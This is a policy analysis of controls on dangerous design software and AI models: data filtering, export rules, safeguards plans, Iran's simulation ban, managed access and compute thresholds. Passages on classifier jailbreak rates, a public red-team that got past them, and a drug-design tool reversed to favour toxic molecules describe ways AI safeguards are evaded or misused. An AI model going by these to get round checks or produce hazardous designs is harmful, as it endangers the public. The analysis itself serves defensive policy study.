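The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, tried this with Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences that it released openly in February 2025. It left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, and the finished model performed poorly on them. In November 2025 James Black and colleagues reported that they had recovered part of the missing ability by training Evo 2 further on some data of the kind left out. The recovery was modest, and on one prediction test the retrained model did only a little better than guessing.

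Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues reported a more encouraging result with language models in August 2025. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the models' other abilities did not suffer. The models also withstood further training on up to 300 million words and word fragments of such text, far more than models with safeguards added after training could. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

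How long such a limit lasts probably depends on how hard the missing data are to get. The sequences that Arc left out are mostly in public databases, so a skilled user can put them back. Nuclear test data are secret, so a model trained without them would be much harder to complete. The limit also depends on whether developers are willing to impose it. In January 2025, Epoch AI published a survey of several hundred biological models, which found that only about 3 percent had any safeguards.

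### Copying, publication and general-purpose programs

Because software is so easy to copy, critics of program controls argue that a single leak can defeat them. The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people have the program. Suppose that each holder has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 1 percent

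with 100 holders, and

1 − 0.9999^26,000 ≈ 93 percent

with 26,000, roughly the number of MCNP copies since 2010. Secrecy therefore suits programs with few users. According to Reno and Freeh, only two sites were supposed to hold the complete collection of weapons codes and data from Los Alamos. A commercial design tool could not earn its developer much money on those terms.

A developer can run a program on its own server and let customers use it remotely without giving them copies. RSICC has proposed a secure server like this for people who have difficulty accessing its codes. Export law mostly doesn't cover such arrangements. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security has long held that a foreigner's use of commercial or dual-use software on an American server is not an export if the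 user can't download the software or receive any code. Putting a program on a control list can therefore keep copies from leaving the country without stopping foreigners from using it remotely.

Keeping an AI model inside the country does not fully protect it either. Khlaaf and colleagues note that attackers can query a model remotely and train their own model on its outputs. Copying a narrow design tool this way might take fewer queries than copying a general model, because there is less to imitate.

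Publication is harder to control in countries that protect free speech. In March 1979 an American judge barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had put together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information. Even the "born secret" rule was of little use once the information was public.

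Courts have also considered whether publishing computer programs is protected speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, and held that the export rules on such source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in the meantime. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the US Constitution protects source code as speech, but left the government some room to regulate what the code makes a computer do. Neither case settles whether a government could stop someone from publishing a dangerous design tool, or whether model weights count as speech.

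The exemption for published software gives developers an incentive to publish controlled programs, because doing so often ends the control. A company may need a licence to send a program to one customer in China, but it usually does not need one to put the same program on the internet for everyone. The model-weight rule had the same gap, because it applied only to closed models. The exemption exists because controlling material that anyone can download would burden almost only honest users.

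The third objection is that general-purpose programs don't fit any definition based on function. In 1976 John Hallquist, an engineer at Livermore, wrote DYNA3D to simulate what happens to a nuclear bomb when it hits the ground. Livermore released the source code to the public in 1978, and a commercial descendant, LS-DYNA, became one of the standard programs for simulating car crashes. A definition based on what the program calculates could hardly have covered bomb simulations without also covering car simulations, because both calculate how structures deform on impact.

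Optimizers are even more general, but the simulators inside them are tied to particular subjects and so are easier to define. A government worried about one hazard would do better to restrict the specialised simulators and the data behind them, and leave the optimizers alone. Restricting simulators works for weapons codes, but not where an ordinary engineering simulator is good enough for the harmful design. In that case a government would have to forbid the activity itself, as the 2015 nuclear agreement did when it barred Iran from simulating nuclear explosive devices on computers.

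## The case for controlling users and uses

The ban on simulating nuclear explosive devices that Iran accepted in 2015 applied to a purpose, so it covered any program and any computer, however slow. People who favour this kind of control point to how a design tool works. When the antenna engineer switched to a narrow beam, she changed only her scoring code. If her new target had been harmful, her computer's speed rating and her simulator's place on any control list would have been the same. If the hazard lies in the design target, a government should find out what the target is and who is setting it.

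Controlling users and uses would burden even fewer people than controlling programs, because a rule against one purpose doesn't affect people who use the program for legitimate ones. Export law already works partly this way. For example, the 1996 rules treated civilian and military buyers in China differently.

The difficulty is finding out the purpose. Western governments that sold large computers to countries they distrusted worked on this problem from the early 1970s.

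### Safeguards plans

The usual way to control users and uses was a safeguards plan, a set of conditions that the buyer of a supercomputer accepted in return for the export licence. Under the 1984 US-Japan arrangement, the US Commerce Department settled the conditions for each sale informally with the manufacturer. Goodman and colleagues list 24-hour surveillance, software that recorded the computer's activity for auditors to review, and limits on which staff could use the machine.

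When the two governments renegotiated the arrangement in 1991, each gained 30 days to review the other's licence applications. By 1992 the American rules had five levels of safeguards, which depended on the buyer's country:

- The United States and Japan put no controls on sales to each other.
- Major allies such as Britain and France faced minimal requirements.
- Buyers in a larger group, including South Korea and Sweden, needed a safeguards plan.
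- Buyers in some other countries also needed a certificate from their own government.
- Restricted countries such as Iran had to accept every safeguard, and would generally be refused anyway.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out a later standard plan for tier 3 countries. The buyer promised not to use the computer for nuclear explosives, for missiles or drones meant to deliver weapons of mass destruction, or for chemical or biological weapons plants. Security staff had to monitor the computer around the clock, approve every user and change passwords at unpredictable intervals. They had to inspect programs where necessary and remove any that broke the licence conditions. The buyer had to keep usage logs for at least two years, and American officials could visit at short notice to analyse any program that had run on the computer.

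These security staff worked for the buyer, so a government that wanted to misuse the computer would have employed the people guarding against that misuse. The visits and the logs were supposed to make up for this.

The plan defined "computational access" as the ability to create, load or run a program. A bank clerk who typed transactions into an approved program did not have it, so the rules on users mostly did not apply to clerks. This was sensible for a bank but would not work for a design tool, because someone who can only type a target into an approved design program can still request a harmful design. Users in the clerk's position are therefore the ones who need monitoring.

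Most commercial buyers only had to sign the promise. Military users, research institutions and universities got closer scrutiny, especially if outsiders could run programs remotely, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. The MTOPS thresholds are gone, but as of August 2026 the bureau's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still requires exporters to include a signed plan when they apply to send a high-performance computer to a tier 3 country or to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria.

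### Monitored sales to the Soviet Union and China

In 1970 the United States vetoed a British sale of two computers to the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, in the Soviet Union, which it could do because the machines contained American parts. Edward Heath, the British prime minister, appealed to Richard Nixon, who relented. In July 1971 Heath told Parliament that the contract's conditions would ensure that the buyer used the computers, worth over £5 million, solely for peaceful purposes (Hansard, 1971). *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history of British export controls, reports that in return for American approval, Britain was expected to support tight controls on computers at CoCom's next review.

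A US government task force looked much more closely at what monitoring could achieve when IBM proposed to sell a reservation system to Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency. The United States had already approved large computers for the Kama River truck plant and the airline Aeroflot. With two linked processors and 48 disk drives, the Intourist system was the largest American computer yet proposed for a communist country. The task force's chairman was Maurice Mountain, the Defense Department official who later credited export controls with part of the American lead in electronics. Ellsworth (1975) forwarded the task force's report to the Commerce Department in *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth*.

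The task force first looked for a way to modify the processors that would make misuse technically impossible, and concluded that no feasible modification would work. IBM could have disabled floating-point arithmetic, which weapons calculations need and hotel bookings don't, for an estimated $50,000. But the machine loaded the instructions for it from a small disk that IBM supplied with every computer in the series, so Soviet engineers could have borrowed a copy from another installation and restored the arithmetic with a slight change to the wiring. Slowing the processor down instead would have required about $3 million of software changes.

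The remaining safeguard was monitoring. IBM staff would stay at the site for at least three years, and longer if Intourist's own work did not yet occupy the system at least 75 percent of the time. During that period, Intourist would send the US embassy a monthly account of the hours each processor had spent on each kind of work, countersigned by an IBM representative. If American officials thought that more than 25 percent of the running time was inadequately explained, Intourist would have to provide further information. A computer that ran 600 hours a month could therefore have up to 150 unexplained hours before this clause applied. As a last resort, IBM could withdraw its staff, spare parts and software support. The task force also wanted to halve the number of disk drives, at least at first, because drives were easy to move to another computer.

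It concluded that these measures could be reasonably effective against large-scale military use, but found no safeguard against use by the KGB, the Soviet secret police. The KGB had received a daily list of arriving tourists since 1961, and a fast reservation system would also show where each one was staying. The police would need no hidden program, because the ordinary booking records contained this information, so an auditor could have read all the logs and found only bookings.

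Mountain's group added that safeguards only reduce the chance of diversion, so each additional installation that relies on them makes a successful diversion more likely. Ellsworth had serious doubts about approving the sale at all.

China would not accept even this much monitoring. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025) compares two American computers of similar sophistication. The United States turned down the sale of the first, a Burroughs B-7700, in September 1975. It had many possible uses, so it would have needed strict on-site safeguards, which the Chinese refused. The second was a Control Data Cyber 172 for processing seismic data from offshore oil exploration. The French government pressed for approval because Control Data's French subsidiary had the contract. In March 1976 the Commerce Department set conditions that were to last at least three years, but the Chinese buyer rejected them.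 The parties settled on one technician, on site for 18 months and without unrestricted access to the computer, and Washington approved the sale that October.

A narrow purpose makes a computer easier to supervise, because unrelated programs stand out. But the terms of the Cyber 172 sale seem to have depended at least as much on bargaining. Monitoring requires the buyer's consent, and China in the 1970s could choose among French, British, Japanese and American suppliers.

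### Checks after delivery

The same problem affected the inspections of delivered computers that Congress ordered in November 1997. China had resisted such visits since the early 1980s, citing sovereignty. It agreed to them in June 1998, but with conditions. A Chinese ministry would carry out each check, American requests would not be binding, and China would permit no check more than six months after a computer arrived. *Concerns Over High Performance Computer Exporters' Ability to Review End-Users*, part of the Cox committee's 1999 report, described these terms as useless. A Commerce Department official described a slightly better arrangement, in which the American commercial attaché was present at the checks.

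By 12 November 1998, American officials had counted one completed check in China under the agreement and one pending. The agreement exempted computers delivered before it, and most later sales did not meet its conditions for a check. Congress had ordered a check on every machine, but the agreement the government accepted left most of them out.

More visits would not have solved the whole problem. The visiting officials had no special training in computers and could do little more than confirm that the machine was where it should be. Finding out what it had been used for would have meant analysing its internal records, which was expensive and intrusive. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories thought a user could easily hide the real work anyway.

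The safeguards plans included this kind of analysis, but Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did not monitor any computer remotely. They regarded compliance as the exporter's responsibility. This makes the record weaker evidence against controls on use, because the government barely tried the most demanding measures and nobody knows how much they would have caught.

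One known diversion began in December 1996, when a Hong Kong dealer sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a research institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Before delivery, somebody resold it to a "Changsha Science and Technology Institute", and it arrived in Changsha in March 1997. The dealer told Sun that the new owner was an educational institute. When an American diplomat asked China's trade ministry about it, the ministry first denied any military connection, then said that the institute did not exist and that the real buyer was a company with military ties. Sun got the computer back that November. The American enforcement office had acted on information about the buyer, from which it learned more than it would have by inspecting the computer.

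The United States has since begun to penalize refusals. In October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that if a foreign government delayed a check for 60 days, the company would go on a list that restricts its purchases, and after another 60 days it could go on a stricter one. The threat worked, and by December officials had completed checks on about two dozen Chinese companies and taken them off the first list. However, a completed check still mostly confirms that a company exists and has the goods.

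### Section T of the Iran nuclear agreement

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers went further than any safeguards plan, because its ban on simulation applied whether or not anyone had sold Iran a computer. Section T of its first annex prohibited four activities that could help Iran develop a nuclear explosive device. The first was "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". The others concerned certain detonation systems, equipment for measuring explosions, and neutron sources driven by explosives. Iran could ask a joint commission to approve the detonation systems and measuring equipment for non-nuclear work, but not the computer models. Section T had no expiry date.

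In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said of Section T that "our tools are limited". Iran had to declare its nuclear materials and open many of its sites to regular inspection, but it did not have to declare anything under Section T. Critics of the agreement took Amano's remark as an admission that nobody could enforce Section T's ban.

Two defences of the agreement appeared the next month. Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, argued that the inspectors had ample authority. Blanc, who had worked on implementing the agreement at the US State Department, reported that the IAEA thought it could do 90 to 95 percent of the job under the Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors wider access than usual. For the rest, it could use the nuclear agreement's procedure for demanding entry to any site, military or civilian,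 with renewed sanctions if Iran refused. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* added that a flat ban is easier to enforce than a limit, because inspectors who found a forbidden activity would not have to prove what Iran intended by it.

Blanc also opposed an IAEA request for detailed technical specifications of the equipment that Section T covered. He argued that a fixed list might in effect license Iran to work just below the limits. The MTOPS thresholds had given computer buyers a similar opportunity to stay just below a limit.

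Evidence of actual simulation work came later, from one of the agreement's persistent critics. *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* (Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright, 2024) surveyed several hundred recent Iranian scientific publications and examined 157 in detail. It concluded that Iran was probably violating the ban on computer models. By its account, Iran had spread the work among universities, where researchers adapted open-source programs and described the results as civilian nuclear or non-nuclear military research. The paper also argued that simulation is easy to disguise with cover stories that outsiders find hard to assess.

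The method has an obvious weakness because Gorwitz and colleagues chose the 157 articles for their bearing on weapons technology, so it is unsurprising that the articles looked relevant to weapons. It is hard to say how unusual Iran was without a similar search of the literature from other countries with nuclear engineers, such as Brazil or South Korea. It is also a little odd for a covert programme to publish its results, though it would need to publish something to maintain a cover story.

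The two sides were largely answering different questions. Blanc and Brookings were right that inspectors could demand entry to a suspicious site, but both relied on intelligence to identify the site. Intelligence agencies would have little to find with a computer model, because it needs no special building and a physicist can copy it onto another machine before the inspectors arrive. The flat ban also helps less with models than with equipment. A program that calculates how metal behaves under a shock simulates a nuclear device only when somebody gives it the right input file, so inspectors would again have to argue about purpose.

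The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and the inspectors lost some of their authority when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. The UN's sanctions on Iran came back into force in September 2025 after Britain, France and Germany triggered their return, although Russia and China dispute that this was legally valid. On 18 October 2025 Iran declared that all the agreement's restrictions had ended, including the ban on simulation, which was supposed to be permanent but had lasted about a decade on paper.

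### Managed access to AI design tools

A developer who keeps a design tool on its own server can monitor its use much more easily than inspectors could monitor exported supercomputers. Under managed access, only approved users can reach the tool, through a service that can check and record their requests. Because the developer holds the logs and reads the requests, it doesn't have to negotiate visits or rely on buyers to police themselves.

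Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends something similar for advanced AI models in general, to supplement limits on chips. It suggests restricting "what queries can be run, at what scale and by whom". It argues that a rival able to get around one kind of restriction would find it harder to get around several at once. The article has only one sentence on these limits on queries, so the details have to come from practice in biology and chemistry.

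Some developers already check users. Since November 2024, academic researchers have been able to apply to Google DeepMind for the trained parameters of AlphaFold 3, which the company grants at its discretion for non-commercial work. In October 2025, a group led by Microsoft researchers published a study of how DNA suppliers screen orders and deposited its most sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva. Applicants must tell the non-profit who they are and why they want the material. Both providers check an applicant once and then hand over a copy, so they don't see how it is used.

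General-purpose AI services also screen what people ask. Since May 2025 Anthropic has run its strongest models with classifiers, smaller AI models that monitor conversations in real time and block those that appear to seek help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic can exempt vetted users who do legitimate scientific work. In August 2025 OpenAI described a similar programme, which would give approved life-science customers detailed answers on dual-use biology but still refuse questions about making weapons.

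Narrow design tools rarely have anything like this, although screening them might be easier in one respect. Users have to specify the target precisely enough for the program to score designs against it, whereas they can word a request to a chatbot however they like. The service can also examine the finished design. Drug-design software, for example, often predicts toxicity in order to avoid it, so a service could withhold any design with an alarming prediction. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who develop such software, recommended offering chemical models through an online interface so that their developers could control how people used them. Many drug companies would object, because the target of a new drug is a trade secret they would not want to send to somebody else's server.

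### Identical requests and rare ones

Even an operator who reads every request to a service cannot always tell a good purpose from a bad one. An ink-design tool, for example, might take measurements of a colour sample and search for the blend of pigments whose predicted colour is closest. A museum conservator repairing a 1920s poster and a forger printing a fake of it would upload the same measurements. The tool would score every blend the same for both users and give them the same recipe.

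Analysing the request cannot separate the conservator from the forger, because both send the same one. The service could ask for proof that the conservator works at a museum. It could also check its logs and call anyone who requests inks for thirty posters by the same artist in a month. But a large museum might want thirty inks too, and the forger could spread his requests over several accounts. He could also ask for a slightly different colour and correct it by hand, without ever submitting the real target.

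Screening has a further problem when bad requests are rare. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested an early version of the company's classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). On 10,000 artificial attempts to trick the model, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, while the model refused an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations. Suppose that a design service screens equally well and receives a million requests a year, of which 20 are harmful. It would catch about 19 of the 20, and it would also block roughly

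1,000,000 × 0.0038 = 3,800

honest requests. Only one blocked request in about 200 would be harmful, so the service would need people to review the rest or would have to put up with many annoyed customers. Checking users first helps, because it cuts the number of requests without letting in many more bad ones.

The figure of 19 out of 20 is probably too generous, because a determined person can keep trying. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the classifiers, and within a week four of the 339 participants had got the model to answer all eight forbidden questions.

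### Tools outside the service

Managed access stops working once the user has a copy of the tool. A program on the user's own computer sends no requests to anyone, and the user can delete its logs. This is already the usual situation in biology. In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe assessed 57 advanced AI tools for biology and put 13 in their highest category of concern. Eight of the 13 were fully open. User controls can still cover new tools that developers choose to keep on a server, and will be more useful the further those tools are ahead of the open ones.

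Developers could use the ink service to test whether screening catches disguised targets, without working with anything dangerous. The organisers would pick 20 colours that the service must never match and recruit teams to obtain them by any trick, such as using several accounts, inventing a job at a museum, or ordering neighbouring colours and mixing them by hand. Ordinary customers would use the service at the same time, some with honest requests for colours close to the forbidden ones, and the people running the screen would not know which users belonged to the teams. A laboratory would then measure the inks each team had produced.

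The organisers should measure the share of teams that obtained a forbidden ink. The share of requests blocked would be misleading, because a team that fails 50 times and succeeds once still has the ink. The organisers should also count the honest customers the service turned away, and give a second group of teams the same task with only free software and a paint shop. If that group did just as well, the screen would provide very little protection.

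The test would need to be fairly large. If 60 teams tried and all of them failed, the true success rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9 percent

at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. That would be good enough for protecting posters. For a design that could kill many people, a government would want far more attempts, by people with the skill and patience of a state weapons programme.

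## Does the hazard rise with the computing power used?

Unlike a control on programs or users, a limit on computing performance can stop dangerous work only if the work needs a more powerful computer than an ordinary buyer can get. Supporters and critics of performance limits therefore disagree first about how much computing power the work needs, and then about enforcement.

Goodman and colleagues acknowledged in their 1995 study that such limits rest on two assumptions, that performance is what matters most about a computer and that a single number can measure it. They used MTOPS ratings throughout because the export rules gave them little choice. Their evidence supports these assumptions for some military work but undermines them for much more.

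### One number for many kinds of work

A computer's rating describes the most it could do, and programs differ in how much of that they can use. Games (2001), in *Survey and Analysis of the National Security High Performance Computing Architectural Requirements*, expressed this as a share of the computer's peak:

share of peak = (operations in the job / time taken) / theoretical peak speed

Older programs written for vector supercomputers often ran at about 50 percent of the machine's peak speed. When programmers moved the same software to machines built from ordinary microprocessors, the share often fell to 10 percent or less. On these programs, a vector machine could do five times as much work as a microprocessor machine with the same peak. The weights that the United States adopted in 2006 set the difference at a factor of three.

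Software can matter more than either kind of hardware. Goodman and colleagues describe an American military communications network that could not handle the demands on it in late 1990 but ran efficiently by the time the Gulf War's ground attack began in February 1991. The whole improvement came from software, without any upgrade to the computers.

Games interviewed users and programmers in ten areas of defence computing and found that machines built from ordinary microprocessors gave useful results in all of them except codebreaking. Six years earlier, Goodman and colleagues had concluded that codebreaking ran well on networks of ordinary computers and could no longer justify export controls. The two surveys may have covered different codebreaking methods, since trying every possible key divides perfectly among separate computers and other methods may not. Both surveys were also hurried.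 Games's took two weeks, and he called it a small and non-scientific sample.

### The smallest computer that would do

The relevant figure for a control threshold is the minimum computing power an application needs, which is hard to find out. Goodman and colleagues reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications in a three-month study. For most of them, they relied on a database that recorded the computers people were using and the ones they expected to need, not the least powerful ones that would be enough. To learn the minimum, they had to interview the project teams, and they had time to interview only a small fraction of them.

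The people they did ask found the question strange. To an engineer, they wrote, "today's computer almost always seems barely functional", so most had never thought about how much slower a machine they could tolerate. Some of the answers were rather subjective.

These are some of the requirements the study reported, in MTOPS:

| Task | Computer used | Least thought sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 |
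| A competing design for the stealth bomber that became the B-2 | 189 | 189 |
| F-22 fighter | 958 | probably 189 |
| A candidate for the next strike fighter | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Modelling how sound travels in shallow water | up to 21,125 | 8,000 to 9,600 |

The computer used to design the F-117A was 236 times as fast as the slowest one that would have been adequate. A database of computers in use could therefore greatly overstate the computing power a determined foreign programme would need. The study may have named the wrong machine, an IBM 3090, since IBM seems to have introduced that series only in the mid-1980s, when the aircraft was already flying. But the estimate of 0.8 for the minimum speed came from senior scientists at Lockheed, which built the aircraft, and doesn't depend on which IBM computer Lockheed used.

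Goodman and colleagues attribute the F-117A's flat facets to the radar frequencies that the aircraft had to evade. They call the popular explanation, that the computers of the time could not handle curves, a myth.

They say that nobody could have designed the F-22 without a high-performance computer, because lesser equipment could not run the detailed three-dimensional simulations. They also say that the 189 MTOPS mainframe would probably have been enough, and that the 958 MTOPS Cray was simply more economical. These statements seem to contradict each other unless the mainframe counts as a high-performance computer. It nearly did by the standards of its day, since the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer was 195 MTOPS. By 1995 the mainframe was slower than many workstations.

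Every aircraft in the table had a minimum below 4,000 MTOPS, as did more than two-thirds of the weapons research and development tasks for which Goodman and colleagues had data. They thought that governments could no longer control computers of that speed. About 5 percent of the tasks needed 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS, and a smaller number needed at least 10,000.

Some of the demanding tasks were important. One submarine project used a 21,125 MTOPS Cray for runs of 10 to 20 hours and had to repeat them at least 2,000 times. Two thousand runs would take 20,000 to 40,000 hours, or 2.3 to 4.6 years on one machine running continuously. The program did not divide well among many processors, so a country with only slower computers had little chance of reproducing the work.

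The study found no clear minimum for weapons design as a whole, because a team without a deadline could usually accept a slower machine. In military operations, by contrast, nearly every task examined needed at least 7,000 MTOPS. For example, a radar has to identify a missile before it arrives, using a computer that fits on a ship or an aircraft. These operational needs are a good reason to control some powerful computers, but they have little to do with design.

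### Nuclear weapons and the Energy Department's 1998 study

Goodman and colleagues wrote that an ordinary personal computer was enough for a basic nuclear weapon design, so the common belief that designing a weapon took enormous computing power "is not and never was true".

For advanced weapons, meaning second-generation and later designs, the study put the requirement at 1,500 MTOPS or more, plus data from nuclear tests. Without that data, probably no computer then available would have been enough. A country that wanted to stay confident in its old weapons without testing them would want the most powerful computers it could get, although it might find simpler ways to keep them safe. Controls on computers could therefore slow countries that already had nuclear weapons, but would do almost nothing to stop others from getting their first.

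The Energy Department reached similar conclusions in its study of June 1998. According to GAO, the department found that the value of a fast computer depended on how complex the weapon was and, even more, on whether the country had good test data. Its findings differed by country:

- China stood to gain the most, particularly if a ban on nuclear testing took effect.
- India and Pakistan could perhaps make better use of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS than before, because both had collected data from their underground tests that May.
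- Russia would gain less, since it had already tested so much, but fast computers could give it more confidence in its existing weapons.
- A new nuclear state would probably be able to make only rudimentary weapons, and personal computers were adequate for designing those.

Supporters of tighter limits used the study almost at once. *Helping Others Build the Bomb*, a Washington Post opinion article from December 1998, stated that China, India and Pakistan would need computers of about 4 billion operations per second to improve their bombs. That claim is stronger than the finding GAO reported, which put 4,000 MTOPS at the top of a range that India and Pakistan might find useful. A country that would find a faster computer useful can still manage without it. The range was also at or below the level that Goodman and colleagues already considered uncontrollable in 1995.

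The departments that ran the controls disagreed about how much computing power mattered. Commerce told GAO that it was a secondary consideration for many military applications and that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. When GAO asked for the research behind this, Commerce cited only the 1995 study. The Defense Department called high-performance computing an enabling technology for modern warfare and weapons of mass destruction, and cited its contribution to American weapons. Neither department had shown what other countries could do with it. Defense officials had no information on how particular countries would use fast computers for missiles or for chemical, biological or conventional weapons. In 2000, GAO was still criticizing the government for not saying which security interests it was protecting at which performance levels.

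### Rough designs and refined ones

In both the aircraft and the nuclear evidence, a rough design needs very little computing and a refined one can need a great deal. This follows partly from how simulations work. A program that simulates air, water or metal divides space into a grid and time into steps. If the user makes the grid k times finer in all three dimensions, there are k^3 times as many points, and the program usually has to take steps that are k times shorter. The work therefore grows by a factor of

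k^3 × k = k^4.

Making the grid twice as fine takes 16 times the computing, and making it ten times as fine takes 10,000 times as much.

The weather forecasts in the 1995 study roughly fit this. A typical global forecast with points 120 kilometres apart ran on a workstation of about 200 MTOPS, while a military forecast with points 45 kilometres apart needed more than 10,000. The formula gives

200 × (120 / 45)^4 ≈ 10,000 MTOPS.

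The close match is partly luck, because the two forecasts covered different areas and had different deadlines. But it gives an idea of how fast the computing power needed rises as forecasts become more detailed.

A performance limit therefore affects people who want a refined design, such as the Chinese weapons designers who, by the Cox committee's estimate, needed a million MTOPS for full three-dimensional simulations. It can't affect people who are satisfied with a rough design unless the government sets it so low that it also covers ordinary computers. A limit that covered the smallest computer adequate for designing the F-117A would also have covered the Intel 386, which was about seven times as fast and was used in millions of desktop computers.

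### A drug-design tool with its score reversed

AI design tools can have equally low requirements. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues recommended online access to chemical models after an experiment with their own drug-discovery software. The software generated molecules and scored them with predictive models, normally marking down those likely to be toxic. The researchers reversed that part of the score so that the software favoured toxicity. In under six hours on the company's server, it produced about 40,000 molecules that met their criteria. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new structures with higher predicted toxicity.

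They made none of the molecules and withheld the details of the method. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the experiment therefore showed how easily someone could redirect the search, not that any particular new molecule was toxic. A predictive model can be badly wrong about structures unlike those in its training data. Still, the known weapons in the output suggest that the search was at least moving toward toxic molecules.

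The experiment took very little computing. Suppose, probably generously, that the server performed 10^15 operations per second for the full six hours:

6 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 2.2 × 10^19 operations.

California's threshold for AI developers, 10^26 operations, is more than four million times as high. It counts only the operations used to train a model, and reversing the score of a finished tool requires no training. As with the two antennas, the harmless search and the harmful one take about the same amount of computing.

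Chemical searches need little computing power because each candidate molecule is small and the software scores it with a quick prediction instead of a long simulation. The hazard in this case came from the target and the predictive model, and the server would not have looked unusual to anyone.

### Biological models and the 2023 threshold

Models of proteins and DNA need much more computing than that, but still far less than the largest language models. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, among the largest biological models released in 2025, has about 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual rule of thumb gives

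6 × 40 × 10^9 × 9.3 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

The table compares it with two other large models, both trained on proteins: ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, and xTrimoPGLM-100B, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Share of 10^26 | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | 6 × 10^23 | 0.6% | 6 |
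| ESM3, largest version (2024) | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.1% | 11 |
| Evo 2, largest version (2025) | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.2% | 22 |

All three are also below the European threshold of 10^25.

The last column refers to the separate threshold for biological models in the US executive order of October 2023. This threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold, and applied to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Developers of models above either threshold had to tell the government about their plans, their security and their tests for dangerous capabilities. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department issued a fuller definition, and both lapsed when Trump revoked the order about fifteen months later.

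*Breaking Down the Biden AI EO Screening DNA Synthesis and Biorisk*, an analysis from Georgetown University's CSET, concluded that the lower threshold would give biological models more oversight than general-purpose ones. This was only partly true at the time, because few biological models had reached that threshold. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified xTrimoPGLM-100B as exceeding the threshold sixfold and counted more than a dozen other models within a factor of ten of it. A Chinese team had trained xTrimoPGLM-100B, so an American reporting duty probably would not have applied.

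The word "primarily" also left a gap. Epoch AI estimated that public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences. If they average 200 amino acids each, that comes to

7 × 10^9 × 200 = 1.4 × 10^12 amino acids.

A language model trained with 10^25 operations typically learns from about ten trillion words and word fragments. Its developer could include every known protein and still have only about 14 percent biological data. The general threshold of 10^26 operations would then apply, and the developer would not have to report the model, although it might match a smaller, purely biological model that had to be reported.

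Even so, the lower threshold suited biological models better than the general one. It would have covered all three models in the table if American companies had trained them, but not most academic work. The drug-discovery experiment used far too little computing power to reach it.

Biological models may eventually pass 10^26 as well. Epoch AI found that their training compute had grown 8- to 10-fold a year over six years, but its later *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage* described a sharp rise from 2017 to 2021 followed by a relative slowdown. From xTrimoPGLM-100B in mid-2023 to Evo 2 in February 2025, the largest training compute grew about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a successor to Evo 2 would reach 10^26 around the end of 2029. At 9-fold a year, it would do so by late 2026. Two models are a poor basis for a trend, so the date is very uncertain.

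A threshold that rises with the largest models would widen the gap. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) considers a rule that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It estimates that the rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 models in the coming years, which is convenient for regulators. But the compute used for leading models has grown four to five times a year, so the threshold would keep rising further above the biological models unless their compute grew equally fast.

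### More computing still makes better models

Defenders of limits based on computing power can accept all of this and reply that the best designs still require the most computing. Some evidence from biology supports this. Epoch AI reports that protein language models have benefited greatly from larger size and more training, and that xTrimoPGLM-100B outperformed a smaller model from Meta on most benchmark tasks.

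The reply is stronger if the main danger is refinement. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says that chatbots might help novices do what experts already can, while some biological tools might advance science far enough to make attacks deadlier. If GovAI is right, the most worrying biological tools resemble advanced nuclear weapons more than first-generation ones, and a limit on computing power might delay them. But GovAI expects reporting rules designed for very large chatbots to do little about biological tools.

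One difficulty with the reply is that a benchmark score may have little to do with performance on a hazardous task. A model that predicts protein structures slightly better than its predecessor is not necessarily better at producing the one design a malicious user wants, and the older model may already have been good enough.

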